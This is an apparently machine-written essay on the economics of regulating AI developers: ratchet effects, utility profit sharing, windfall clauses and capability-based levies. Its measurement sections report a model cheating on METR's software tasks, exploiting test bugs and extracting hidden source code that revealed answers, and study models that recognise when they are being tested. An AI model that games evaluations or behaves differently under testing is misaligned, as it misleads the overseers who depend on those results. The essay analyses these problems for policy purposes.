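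*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that charges as much as it can. A firm carries out a public project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project costs, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its manager works to keep costs down. It pays the firm according to the cost and uses what it learns in the first period to set the terms for the second. It can't promise to ignore what it learns, and the firm can leave at any time.

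"The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts" proves that when firms' abilities vary continuously, no first-period scheme can get every firm to reveal how able it is. The proof compares firms that differ only slightly. Suppose one developer would build to 10 and make 500 a year, and another would build to 9 and make 450. In year two, the regulator takes all the profit it believes a developer can make. If the abler developer builds to 10 in year one, it keeps that year's 500 and loses all of its year-two profit. If it builds to 9 instead, it makes 495 in year one. In year two it builds to 10, makes 500 and pays 450, so it keeps 545 over the two years.

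The regulator could pay the stronger developer a reward of 45 in year one for showing 10. But the weaker developer can also build to 10, at a loss of only about 6, and collect the reward. In year two, the regulator sets the fee at 500, and the weaker developer leaves because it would make only 450. It would have kept nothing in year two anyway, so it comes out about 39 ahead. The reward brings both developers to 10, so the regulator still can't tell them apart.

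The regulator has more room with the original pair. A reward between 120 and 133 would be enough to make the able developer show 10 but too little to attract the one that would normally build to 6. Separating developers that are close in ability takes more extreme measures. To distinguish the developer at 10 from the one at 9, the regulator could reward only models above about *k* = 13, but it would then be paying a developer to build a much more capable model than that developer would have built with no policy.

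An AI company can leave a state more easily than an electricity supplier can, because the supplier's power lines are fixed in place. If a state offered cheap land or a year without charges to the developers with the best results, a weaker developer could overspend on one impressive model, accept the offer and leave when the charges rose.

Laffont and Tirole find that a regulator who already has a good idea of how able the firms are usually does best by setting almost all of them the same target. The alternative is a very complicated scheme in which very different firms still make the same choice. If effort gets harder at a steady rate, firms can sort themselves into distinct groups only when the groups' cost levels are far enough apart, and the minimum gap grows with the importance of the second period. A regulator might therefore learn a developer's broad tier but not where it stands within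 that tier.

A common target doesn't necessarily reduce total effort. In one standard case, average first-period effort is the same as if the regulator could commit to its terms. But the distribution of effort changes, because able firms meet the target easily while the weakest have to work very hard. For AI, this suggests that a single capability-based target could leave the strongest developers with plenty of unused ability and put the most pressure on the weakest.

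### Why regulators don't bind themselves

Commitment means that a regulator binds itself not to change the terms in response to what it learns. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could do this would offer the same terms in both periods, and the ratchet effect would disappear. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner never loses by being able to commit, because it could commit to whatever it would have done otherwise.

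They give several reasons why planners usually don't. A promise may not be believable if the planner has the power to break it, and a successor may not feel bound by it. A plan covering many years and many firms takes a lot of work to write. The planner may also learn something important unrelated to the firm's results, and a plan that allowed for every such discovery would have to be extremely detailed.

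All of these reasons apply to AI. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, New York's new office can make rules, and a new US administration can reverse its predecessor's policy. The US government has already changed its terms for Nvidia's chip sales to China several times.

Even if a regulator could commit to fixed terms, it might not want to. Promising to leave a threshold alone for five years would be risky, because a model below the threshold might become able to help build a weapon after two years. A known revision rule, like the one Weitzman's manager faces, would leave the regulator some room to respond, but Weitzman's result shows that even a known rule can greatly weaken incentives.

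### Evidence from workplaces and experiments

Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. They also cite petrol station operators whose landlords raise the rent sharply when business goes well. These cases suggest that people recognise the incentive, but they don't show how common it is or how much it reduces output.

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested the effect more directly through laboratory experiments. They studied workers on performance pay who expected employers to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market but almost disappeared with it, as their theoretical model had predicted.

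Laffont and Tirole suggest a reason for this kind of result. In their model, a firm's opportunities outside the relationship stay the same whatever it does, so it may try to look inefficient. But a worker in a competitive market, where pay depends on how employers judge past performance, wants to look able because other employers will then offer more. Hiding ability would spare the worker a tougher target, but the worker would lose those offers.

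Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. A company may raise a manager's target after a good year because the business has grown, so the higher target is no harder to meet. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022) show in *The Ratchet Effect* that tests used in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where none exists. They propose testing whether a good year leads managers to see their next target as harder, and apply this test to senior managers' answers in nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019.

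The same distinction matters for AI, where models improve quickly everywhere. Suppose a regulator raises its threshold by 20% in a year when falling costs make a 20% better model as easy for every developer to build as last year's was. The higher threshold doesn't punish the developer that did best last year. To find a ratchet effect, a researcher would have to show that a developer's own results made its later terms harder to meet than they would otherwise have been, and that the developer held back as a result.

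Some economists also dispute the conventional account of Soviet managers. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues studied managers who received a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. They found that these managers would produce below their potential only under certain conditions, and that a ratchet could even induce them to reveal how fast their factories' average capacity was growing. A regulator therefore can't assume that every target based on past results will lead firms to hold back.

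Employers sometimes overcome the problem through reputation. Bhaskar gives the example of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer whose workers trust it not to cut their pay per piece when they produce more. The company earned that trust over decades. An AI oversight office that opened last year has no such record, and the legislature can change its terms.

### How much of this applies to AI

In a competitive labour market, like the one in the Charness experiment, workers can leave a demanding employer for another. An AI developer can't change regulators without leaving the jurisdiction, so the experiment doesn't show that competition between developers will remove the ratchet effect. Competition for customers works differently and doesn't always reduce the effect.

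In the earlier race between developers, each unit of capability also wins 40 of business from a rival. With the rival at *k* = 14, the able developer builds to 14 and makes 420, and the weaker one builds to 8.4 and makes 28. As before, the regulator takes half of inferred profit in year two.

| | No rival | Rival at *k* = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Able developer's best choice | 10 | 14 |
| Weaker developer's best choice | 6 | 8.4 |
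| Cost to the able developer of imitating the weaker one | 80 | 157 |
| Saving on next year's fee | 100 | 196 |

Rivalry almost doubles the cost of holding back, but it also almost doubles the saving, because it widens the gap in profits between the two developers. Holding back still pays only if next year's money is worth more than 80% of this year's. This assumes that customers come back. By stopping at 8.4, the able developer loses 224 of business in year one. If the rival still has more than about 18% of that business in year two, holding back no longer pays, even with no discounting.

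Many AI customers can switch models easily, so a developer that lost them by holding back could win them back later. Companies that have built products around one model may find switching harder. Investors and engineers may also favour whichever developer appears to be ahead, and after a year of weak results a developer could lose funding and staff that it can't quickly recover. The leading developers would therefore probably lose a lot by really holding back. These pressures do less to stop a developer from showing customers its best model while making that model look weaker to the regulator, which is a problem for testing and disclosure to address.

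Fast progress can weaken the reason to hold back, because a good result this year is less informative if a developer's advantage may soon vanish. Suppose an able developer in the example without a rival has a probability *q* of remaining able next year and otherwise becomes weak. A regulator that knows this will charge 150 + 100*q* after seeing a 10, so holding back saves only 100*q*. With no discounting, holding back is worthwhile only if *q* is above 80%. A lead may be more likely to meet this condition if it rests on a huge stock of chips rather than one clever method. Laffont and Tirole's result still holds when ability is almost constant from one period to the next, but they don't test it for rapid changes in the leading firm.

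Quick replacement also makes it cheaper to hold back briefly. If the regulator assesses developers once a year, on December 31, the able developer can delay its best model from November to January instead of spending the whole year at *k* = 6. Two months at *k* = 6 instead of 10 cost it about 13, and it still saves 100. The regulator could prevent this by monitoring developers throughout the year, without changing their charges more often.

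Rapid progress also forces regulators to revise their rules, and developers don't know some of what regulators need to learn either. Bhaskar notes that when a firm installs new equipment, employer and workers both have to discover how much output is reasonable. In his model of this kind of learning, no scheme can sustain an intermediate level of effort today. A developer and a regulator could therefore face this problem even if they were equally unsure how hard it would be to build a better model.

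Revisions do less damage when they depend on the whole industry's results. Suppose five developers share a target, and the regulator raises it by half of their average surplus over it. One developer's extra unit then raises the next target by only a tenth of a unit. At an interest rate of 10%, the extra unit keeps five-sixths of its value, compared with one-sixth when the target depends on that developer alone. Most AI thresholds already apply equally to all developers. Under a rule based on the single best model, however, the leader's results alone would determine the next change.

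On this reasoning, the incentive to hold back is strongest when a regulator bases a large charge on each developer's own results and the developer has a lead it expects to keep. New York's charge is small and doesn't depend on test results, so it gives developers almost no reason to hold back. The EU's rules give them more reason, because good benchmark results can bring extra duties even for a model below the compute threshold, and those duties could last as long as the model is on the market. A developer just below the threshold might therefore prefer a slightly weaker model, particularly if it has few European customers to lose.

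## What has profit sharing taught about incentives?

In the ratchet examples, the regulator had to guess a developer's profit from the capability of its model. A government that can see the profit can take a share of it directly, as governments have done for decades with telephone, electricity and water companies. That experience is only an analogy for AI, where the evidence so far consists of theoretical models and proposals.

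### A share of profit and a share of revenue

In the running example, a 20% levy on true profit leaves the developer at *k* = 10. A 20% levy on revenue cuts *k* to 8, because it takes 20 of the 100 that each further unit of capability earns, without deducting the cost of building that unit. A levy of 20 per unit of capability also cuts *k* to 8.

The revenue levy also raises more money, 160 instead of 100, but that is not the main reason for the difference. At a rate of about 11.3%, it would raise only 100, and the developer would still cut *k* to about 8.9.

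A revenue levy can also close a business that would survive a profit levy. Suppose the developer has to spend another 450 a year on research, whatever it builds. Its profit at *k* = 10 is then 50, and a 20% profit levy takes 10 of that. Under a 20% revenue levy, it would lose 130 even at *k* = 8.

A real profit levy falls somewhere between the two, because it applies to profit as the law defines it. Any cost that the developer can't deduct makes the levy more like one on revenue:

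| Levy | *k* the developer chooses | Levy paid | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of profit, all costs deductible | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 20% of profit, half of costs deductible | 8.9 | 138 | 356 |
| 20% of revenue | 8 | 160 | 320 |

Delaying a deduction has a similar effect. From 2022 to 2024, US companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, which made research more expensive than other spending.

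Companies also usually can't deduct the return that their shareholders require. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, distinguishes this normal return, the minimum investors need to fund a project, from rent, which is any return above it. A tax can stop an investment if it falls on the normal return, but not if it falls only on rent.

Suppose investors require a 10% annual return, and a data centre that costs $1,000 million pays back $1,120 million a year later. The profit is $120 million, of which $100 million is the normal return and $20 million is rent. A 20% tax on the whole profit takes $24 million. That leaves $96 million, less than the $100 million investors require, so nobody builds the data centre.

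A cash-flow tax avoids this by letting the company deduct the whole investment immediately, though not its interest payments. In the example, the deduction saves $200 million in tax, so investors put up only $800 million. A year later, the government takes 20% of the $1,120 million and investors receive $896 million. They earn 12%, the same as with no tax, because the government is in effect a partner that pays a fifth of the cost and receives a fifth of the return.

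This works only if the company has other profits to deduct the investment from, or if the government pays it the difference. Suppose ten research projects cost 100 each, and the only one that succeeds pays 1,100. If one company runs all ten, it makes a profit of 100 and owes 20 under a 20% levy. If ten start-ups run one each, the successful one makes a profit of 1,000 and owes 200, while the other nine get nothing back. An investor who owned all ten start-ups would lose 100 after the levy. A profit levy without refunds therefore favours large companies, which can deduct losses on failed projects from profits on successful ones.

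Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that it is hard to treat gains and losses equally. They also warn that a high return may be compensation for risk. Investors needed 900 of the successful start-up's profit of 1,000 to recover the cost of the nine failures, even though the whole profit looks like rent. A government that looks only at the winners will overestimate how much it can take without discouraging research.

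### How utilities share profits with customers

US regulators traditionally set a telephone company's prices to cover its costs plus a fair return on its capital. The company had little reason to cut costs, because the regulator would then reduce its prices.

The British government wanted to avoid this when it privatised British Telecom (BT) in the 1980s. Littlechild (2021) recalls that Alan Walters, Margaret Thatcher's economic adviser, suggested an "Output-Related Profits Levy", which resembled a capability-linked levy in reverse and would have given BT a reason to expand its output when telephones were scarce. Littlechild rejected it in favour of a price cap called RPI − X, which lets prices rise each year by up to inflation minus a fixed number, X. If inflation is 5% and X is 3, prices can rise by 2%. The company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs faster than the regulator expected.

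Many US states chose a compromise in which the company shares unusually high profits with its customers. Sappington (2000), in *Price Regulation and Incentives*, describes a typical plan for a company with a target return of 12% on its capital:

| Return on capital | Company's share of each extra dollar earned |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | None, because prices rise to cover the shortfall |
| 8% to 10% | Half |
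| 10% to 14% | All |
| 14% to 16% | Half |
| Above 16% | None |

A simpler version, the earnings band, has no range in which the company and its customers split earnings. In Sappington's example, the company keeps all earnings between an 11% and 13% return, customers receive anything above 13%, and prices rise if the return falls below 11%. Virginia used such a plan in 1993.

Profit sharing makes extreme profits less likely, but it also weakens the incentive to cut costs. Suppose a company with $1 billion of capital could save $10 million a year by reorganising, and its managers would accept the extra work and stress for $6 million. At a return of 12%, the company keeps the whole saving, so the reorganisation is worthwhile. At 14%, it keeps only half, or $5 million, which is less than the managers would require. Because their effort doesn't appear in the accounts, customers share the saving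 without compensating the managers. A developer that can't deduct its research costs faces the same problem.

Sappington notes that under the usual plan, a company that has already cut its costs a lot gets the smallest reward for cutting further. He argues that a different pattern would give companies a stronger reason to pursue large savings.

Oregon used revenue sharing instead of profit sharing from 1992 to 1996. Under a typical revenue-sharing plan, a telephone company keeps all its revenue up to $50 per line and half of any revenue above that. Suppose a company already above that threshold could sell a customer another service for $10 that costs $6 to provide. If it had to share half of its profit, it would keep $2 and make the sale. If it had to share half of its revenue, it would lose $1 on the sale, because it would keep only $5, so it wouldn't offer the service. But revenue sharing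 preserves the incentive to cut costs, because the company keeps every dollar it saves.

### Moving costs

Profit sharing also gives companies a reason to shift costs from one business to another on paper. Suppose a telephone company keeps half of its extra profit from regulated services and all of its profit from an unregulated business. If it records $1 million of the unregulated business's costs under the regulated services, its regulated profit falls by $1 million, but it loses only $500,000 of that. Its unregulated profit rises by $1 million, so it gains $500,000 overall without changing its operations.

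Both businesses share some costs, such as the cost of a cable that carries regulated and unregulated services, so even an honest company has to divide them. Sappington describes how the method of dividing them can distort the company's decisions. If regulators divide shared costs by sales, for example, a company that sells more unregulated services has to assign more of the shared cost to them, so it may sell too few. It may also choose technology with higher shared costs than necessary.

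A levy on AI profits would have the same problem at companies that also sell advertising or cloud computing. Under a 20% levy, a company that moved $100 million of its advertising costs into its AI division would cut its levy by $20 million. A company that sells only AI has fewer other costs to move.

### Reviews and windfall taxes

Price caps were supposed to avoid these problems, but a regulator has to reset a cap every few years and usually looks at the company's costs to do so. As the economics consultancy Oxera (2018) describes it, the company keeps what it saves during the period but reveals how low its costs can go. The regulator then uses those costs as the starting point for the next cap, and customers get the benefit.

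The value of a saving therefore depends on its timing. A company that finds a way to save £10 million a year at the start of a five-year cap keeps £50 million. If it finds the same saving in the fifth year, it keeps only £10 million, so it may prefer to wait until after the review. Sappington notes that if the regulator reviews prices often enough, a price cap may encourage no more cost-cutting than the older system did.

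Regulators sometimes change the terms before the review. Britain's telecommunications regulator had set BT's X at 4.5 until at least 1992, but raised it to 6.25 in 1991. If companies expect such early changes, the original plan's incentives are much weaker.

By the mid-1990s, the British public was unhappy with the utilities' profits. Mayer and Vickers (1996), in *Profit-sharing regulation*, report that some people believed price caps gave the companies unwarranted profits and placed too great a burden on regulators. Many thought Britain was drifting towards some form of profit regulation.

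The following year, a new Labour government introduced a one-off windfall tax on the privatised utilities, which raised about £5.2 billion. The government valued each company at nine times its average yearly profit after tax over up to four years after privatisation, subtracted the price the state had sold it for, and took 23% of the difference. A company that had sold for £1 billion and earned an average of £200 million a year would have been valued at £1.8 billion and taxed 23% of £800 million, or £184 million.

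For a company taxed on four full years, each extra £1 million of yearly profit added £4 million to total profit and £2.07 million to the tax. The government had in effect taxed those profits at about 52%, on top of the corporation tax the companies had already paid.

The companies had already made the relevant decisions, so the tax couldn't change them and, in that narrow sense, did no harm to incentives. But investors who expect a similar tax in the future will treat it as a cost of success and fund fewer risky projects. A one-time tax on AI companies, such as Sanders's proposed 50% share tax, raises the same concern.

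It is hard to establish how strongly investors react. Grout and Zalewska find that differences in the cost of capital between regulated British sectors have stayed surprisingly stable, even though only some sectors faced major regulatory changes, such as a cap on household energy tariffs. This is mildly reassuring, but utilities have steady customers. Investors in an AI start-up depend much more on the chance of an enormous profit, which a windfall tax would reduce.

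### Evidence from telephone and electricity companies

Every US state regulated telephone companies' returns before 1985, and by 1996 price caps had become the most common system. Abel (2000) reviewed studies of the change and found that companies generally changed their behaviour more under pure price caps than under caps combined with profit sharing, which supports the theory that sharing weakens incentives.

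Profit sharing still appears to have been better than traditional regulation in some respects. *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) examined data from 1986 to 1999 and found that companies modernised their networks more under price caps or profit sharing than under traditional regulation. Their costs were also lower under these schemes where they faced enough local competition.

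Two details in Sappington's survey make these results harder to interpret. First, companies on sharing plans often earned too little to have to share anything, so they may have behaved much as they would have under a price cap. Second, some states required companies to modernise in return for the new rules. California required $415 million of modernisation spending before a three-year plan that began in 1990, and Vermont required more than $280 million. Some of the extra investment may have come from these conditions rather than from the chance to keep more profit.

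The best rate of sharing depends on how much the regulator knows. *Optimal Sliding Scale Regulation* (Hawdon, Hunt and colleagues, 2005) used data from the 12 regional electricity companies in England and Wales to compare a simple price cap with a sliding scale, in which the allowed price depends on the company's costs. Under the paper's scale, an inefficient company passes almost all of any cost saving on to customers, while a very efficient one keeps nearly all of it. The sliding scale produced significant gains for society when the regulator was very unsure of the companies' costs. However, the model covers a single period, so the companies don't worry about what the regulator will do with the information later.

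British energy regulation has since moved further towards sharing. Jamasb (2020) describes plans to let network companies keep a smaller part of their cost savings and to adjust their returns. An AI regulator would know even less about developers' costs than energy regulators know about electricity networks, which is a reason to share profits. It would also have reason to take only a small share, so that developers keep looking for better methods.

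The profit level at which sharing begins can also affect investment. In the model in *Profit Sharing and Investment by Regulated Utilities*, sharing doesn't reduce a company's total investment if it begins only at high enough profits, but it may delay later investments if it begins at low ones.

### A promise to share extreme profits

The Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, relies on a very high profit threshold. AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise seemed cheap.

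In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company donates nothing until its profits reach 0.1% of the world's yearly output. It then donates 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion donates $9 billion from the first bracket and $200 billion from the second. That is $209 billion in total, or about 10% of its profit.

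Critics object that the top rate would still discourage investment. If a company couldn't deduct the donation, an investment that returns 20% before tax would return 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the cap leaves companies a reason to invest even when profits are enormous, that companies will sign only if it suits them, and that some of the innovation the clause discourages might have harmed other people. O'Keefe accepts that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat but thinks the benefits are probably larger.

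The second reply is weak, because a company can sign when the promise costs little and later lose its reason to invest. The third is stronger if harm and extreme profits tend to occur together, but a highly profitable model isn't necessarily dangerous.

Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed. One solution would be to exempt profits belonging to shares that a company issues after signing. If a company had 80 shares when it signed and then issued 10 more, the top rate would fall from 50% to about 44%. But a start-up that kept issuing shares could eventually reduce its obligation to almost nothing.

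A company with a huge profit would have a strong incentive to look for such loopholes. With world output of $110 trillion, a company that earned $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion under the schedule, so it could afford to spend almost that much on avoiding payment. If lawyers had drafted the clause on a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by up to 200,000 to one. This doesn't mean that it would win, because extra money helps less and less once a company has hired the best lawyers. But the recipients of a private promise could not rewrite the contract to close a loophole, as a legislature could with a tax.

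### When sharing the prize makes a race safer

Profit sharing might also affect how much risk developers take to win a race to build transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier model of such a race. Each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows the developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

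A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win has a value that depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0.5, it is half as bad as a disaster and so worth 0.5. When developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

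If both developers have promised to give away about 71% of the prize to causes that each values at 60% as much as winning the money itself, a safe win is worth about 0.71 to a developer and a rival's safe win about 0.57. These values are close enough that the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, even though it gives away most of the prize.

Developers may also want to sign before they know who will lead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two developers, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23% and each developer's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both promise to donate the entire prize, neither has any reason to cut safety, so the danger disappears. Each is therefore willing to sign if it values the donations at least 58% as much as winning. With five developers, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 45%, and this threshold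 falls to about 33% because a more dangerous race makes the promise more valuable.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This removes the fear of being the only one to give money away, but it also lets any competitor block the clause by refusing.

Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to abandon the promise after learning who was ahead, because they could usually still find a clause they all preferred to none. But they might not keep the one they signed. In the example with two developers, suppose they value donations at 60% and have promised everything. Under the model's formulas, the leader would do better with no clause if its lead were above 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time. A leader that far ahead can already choose a lot of safety, so it loses more from the clause than it gains. The promise would have to be legally binding to survive.

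The result also depends on developers caring about what the money pays for. If they considered the donations worthless, the clause would reduce the value of winning and losing by the same proportion and leave safety unchanged. An ordinary profit tax would likewise not affect the race if developers saw no value in how the government spent the money.

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks argues that a windfall clause could even make winning the AI race more attractive to the people in charge. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that makes $1 trillion in profit. Without a clause, the executive's share is $100 billion. With a clause that takes half of the profit, the share falls to $50 billion, but the executive may also decide how to donate $500 billion. An executive who values control over a dollar of donations at more than 10 cents would be better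 off with the clause.

Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally, but their model can show what happens when they don't. Suppose the winner gives away half of the prize and values the donations at 90% of the money, while its rival values them at only 20%. With the same lead of 0.2, safety falls from 0.4 to about 0.32, so the clause makes the race more dangerous.

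Larks's preferred remedy is for companies to name the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. An independent trust could also work, although Larks knows of no company that has both signed such a promise and set up a binding trust. The argument rests on a guess about what executives want, but it applies equally to a levy whose proceeds go into a fund that the winning developer helps to run.

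### What carries over to a levy on capability

The lessons about reviews apply to any levy, whether the regulator measures results in profit or in test scores. Britain's experience also suggests that public anger at high profits can lead a government to change terms it had meant to keep.

Capability levies have a different form of the hidden-effort problem. A levy is charged on the result without deducting the cost of achieving it, so it discourages capability even if the accounts record every cost perfectly. It also encourages companies to move capability outside what the regulator measures, much as profit sharing encourages them to move costs between divisions.

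Only profit levies are neutral, and neutrality isn't always an advantage. In the example with 20 of harm per unit, a perfect profit levy would not reduce the harm at all. Korinek and Lockwood argue for taxing rents as a way to raise revenue, and they leave aside taxes meant to change behaviour. A government that wants to raise revenue and reduce the harm could charge 20 per unit for the harm and also take 20% of profit.

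In that case, the developer should be able to deduct the capability levy before working out its profit. It then builds to *k* = 8, as it would under the capability levy alone. Without the deduction, it builds only to 7.5, as though the levy were 25 per unit. Senator Schatz's draft tax on AI companies' revenue is explicitly non-deductible, so it would affect developers' decisions more than its headline rate suggests.

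## Can a regulator measure how capable a model is?

A tax office can charge only for what it can define and check. The law defines profit, although companies and governments argue about which costs to deduct. Capability has no equivalent definition, and the running example assumes that anyone can look up *k*. The evidence on measurement below comes from AI models rather than from analogies with other industries. But no developer owed money based on these results, and a levy would give developers new reasons to influence them.

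### Two scores for one model

In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules itself. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in two ways in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

The two tests used different harnesses, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

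ARC Prize also varied the amount of reasoning effort. These are four of its six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a levy were $1 million per percentage point, OpenAI could owe from $17.5 million to $99.9 million for the same model. A notch at 80% would apply to Astra in every Provider Adapter run but no Standard run.

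The Standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, but customers will often use a model with its maker's own features, so the test may understate what they can do with it. The Provider Adapter comes closer to real use, but it lets a developer design part of the test that determines its levy.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on a different harness, called Standard. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was about 55 points instead of 92. A regulator that changed harnesses between two models would tax the effect of the change as though the model had improved.

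### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

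The result depends on how METR scores these attempts. The last column shows what a levy of $1 million per hour would cost:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $11.3 million |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $71 million |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Over $270 million |

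When a model cheats on a test task, the evaluator can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, and each choice could be defended in a tax dispute. METR's standard method is to count a failure, because a model that copies the answer hasn't done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a way around the rules is a skill a regulator may want to know about. Discarding the attempts avoids the argument, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

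METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Even if the law settled how to treat cheating, the first interval alone is wide enough that the bill could be $5 million or $40 million. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. OpenAI could therefore owe less on its new flagship than Anthropic owed on an older model, partly because OpenAI's model cheated so much.

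The unit of measurement affects the bill too. Suppose the levy charged $3 million for each doubling of the time horizon above one hour, instead of $1 million for each hour. The bills for the three results would then be about $10.5 million, $18 million and at least $24 million. The largest would be a little over twice the smallest, compared with 24 times under the hourly rate. But a charge per doubling adds very little when a model goes from 100 hours to 110, so it suits a regulator only if harm rises slowly with the time horizon.

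### Why a low score is weak evidence

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't bring out what it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the test's public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human player scored 48%.

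The harness worked as intended. ARC Prize had deliberately kept it simple so that different companies' models would face the same conditions. OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled its staff, but a developer taxed on its score would have had less reason to investigate.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what has to be true before a failed test can show that a model is safe:

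- The testers have thought of every way in which the model could do serious harm.
- The model could not do the dangerous task without also succeeding at the simpler task that stands in for it.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

The last assumption is easier to justify for misuse than for a model acting on its own. Testers trying to rule out misuse need to get at least as much out of the model as a criminal could, and a developer can help by giving them more access than the public has. Ruling out dangerous independent action requires getting close to the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently show that testers had done so.

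A high score takes fewer assumptions to interpret than a low one. If a model finds a security hole in a test without cheating, it can find security holes, whatever harness the testers used. A test therefore usually gives a minimum for capability, and a levy based on test scores applies only to the capability that testers managed to demonstrate.

In the running example, suppose testers bring out only 80% of each model's capability. A levy of 20 per measured unit is then a levy of 16 per unit of actual capability, and the developer builds to *k* = 8.4 instead of 8. The regulator could correct for this by raising the rate. The problem is harder if testers bring out 80% of the capability of one developer's model and 40% of another's. The second developer then faces an actual rate of 8, builds to 9.2 and pays about 74, while the first builds a weaker model and pays about 134.

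### Noise, mistakes and tests that run out

Test results also vary by chance, and near a threshold this changes what developers build. Under the earlier notch, a developer pays a fee of 100 once *k* reaches 9. If the regulator could measure *k* exactly, a developer that would otherwise build to 10 would stop just below 9. If the measured score instead has a standard error of 1, a model just below 9 has almost an even chance of scoring above 9. The developer therefore stops at about 7.9, where it still has roughly a 13% chance of having to pay.

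The rules would also have to specify which run counts. With the same standard error, the lowest score from five honestly conducted runs is on average about 1.2 units below the true value, which would be enough to avoid many bills.

Mistakes in a test can shift the score in either direction. A model loses points for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, and it can gain points without the skill if the answer has leaked. For example, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It made the change in a revised system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) after an improved check found three more unintended solutions. The correction hardly matters for research, but it would cancel the whole fee under a notch at 83.8%.

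A test stops being useful when models approach the top score, a problem researchers call saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI describes each result as the limit of what the test can measure. Saturation also appears in the ARC-AGI-3 table, where changing the reasoning effort moves Astra's score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but by about 3 under the Provider Adapter.

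Once models reach the top score on a test, a levy based on that score becomes a flat fee. A developer whose model already scores 100% pays nothing more for a much better one, so the marginal rate falls to zero for the most capable models, which the levy is meant to target. The regulator can switch to a harder test, but it then has to decide how a score of 40% on the new test compares with scores on the old one. Developers could reasonably see that decision as a chance for the regulator to raise their bills.

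### Models that recognise a test

A test score is also a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking each to classify records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions as one or the other.

The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record from a test and one that isn't, the model will rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

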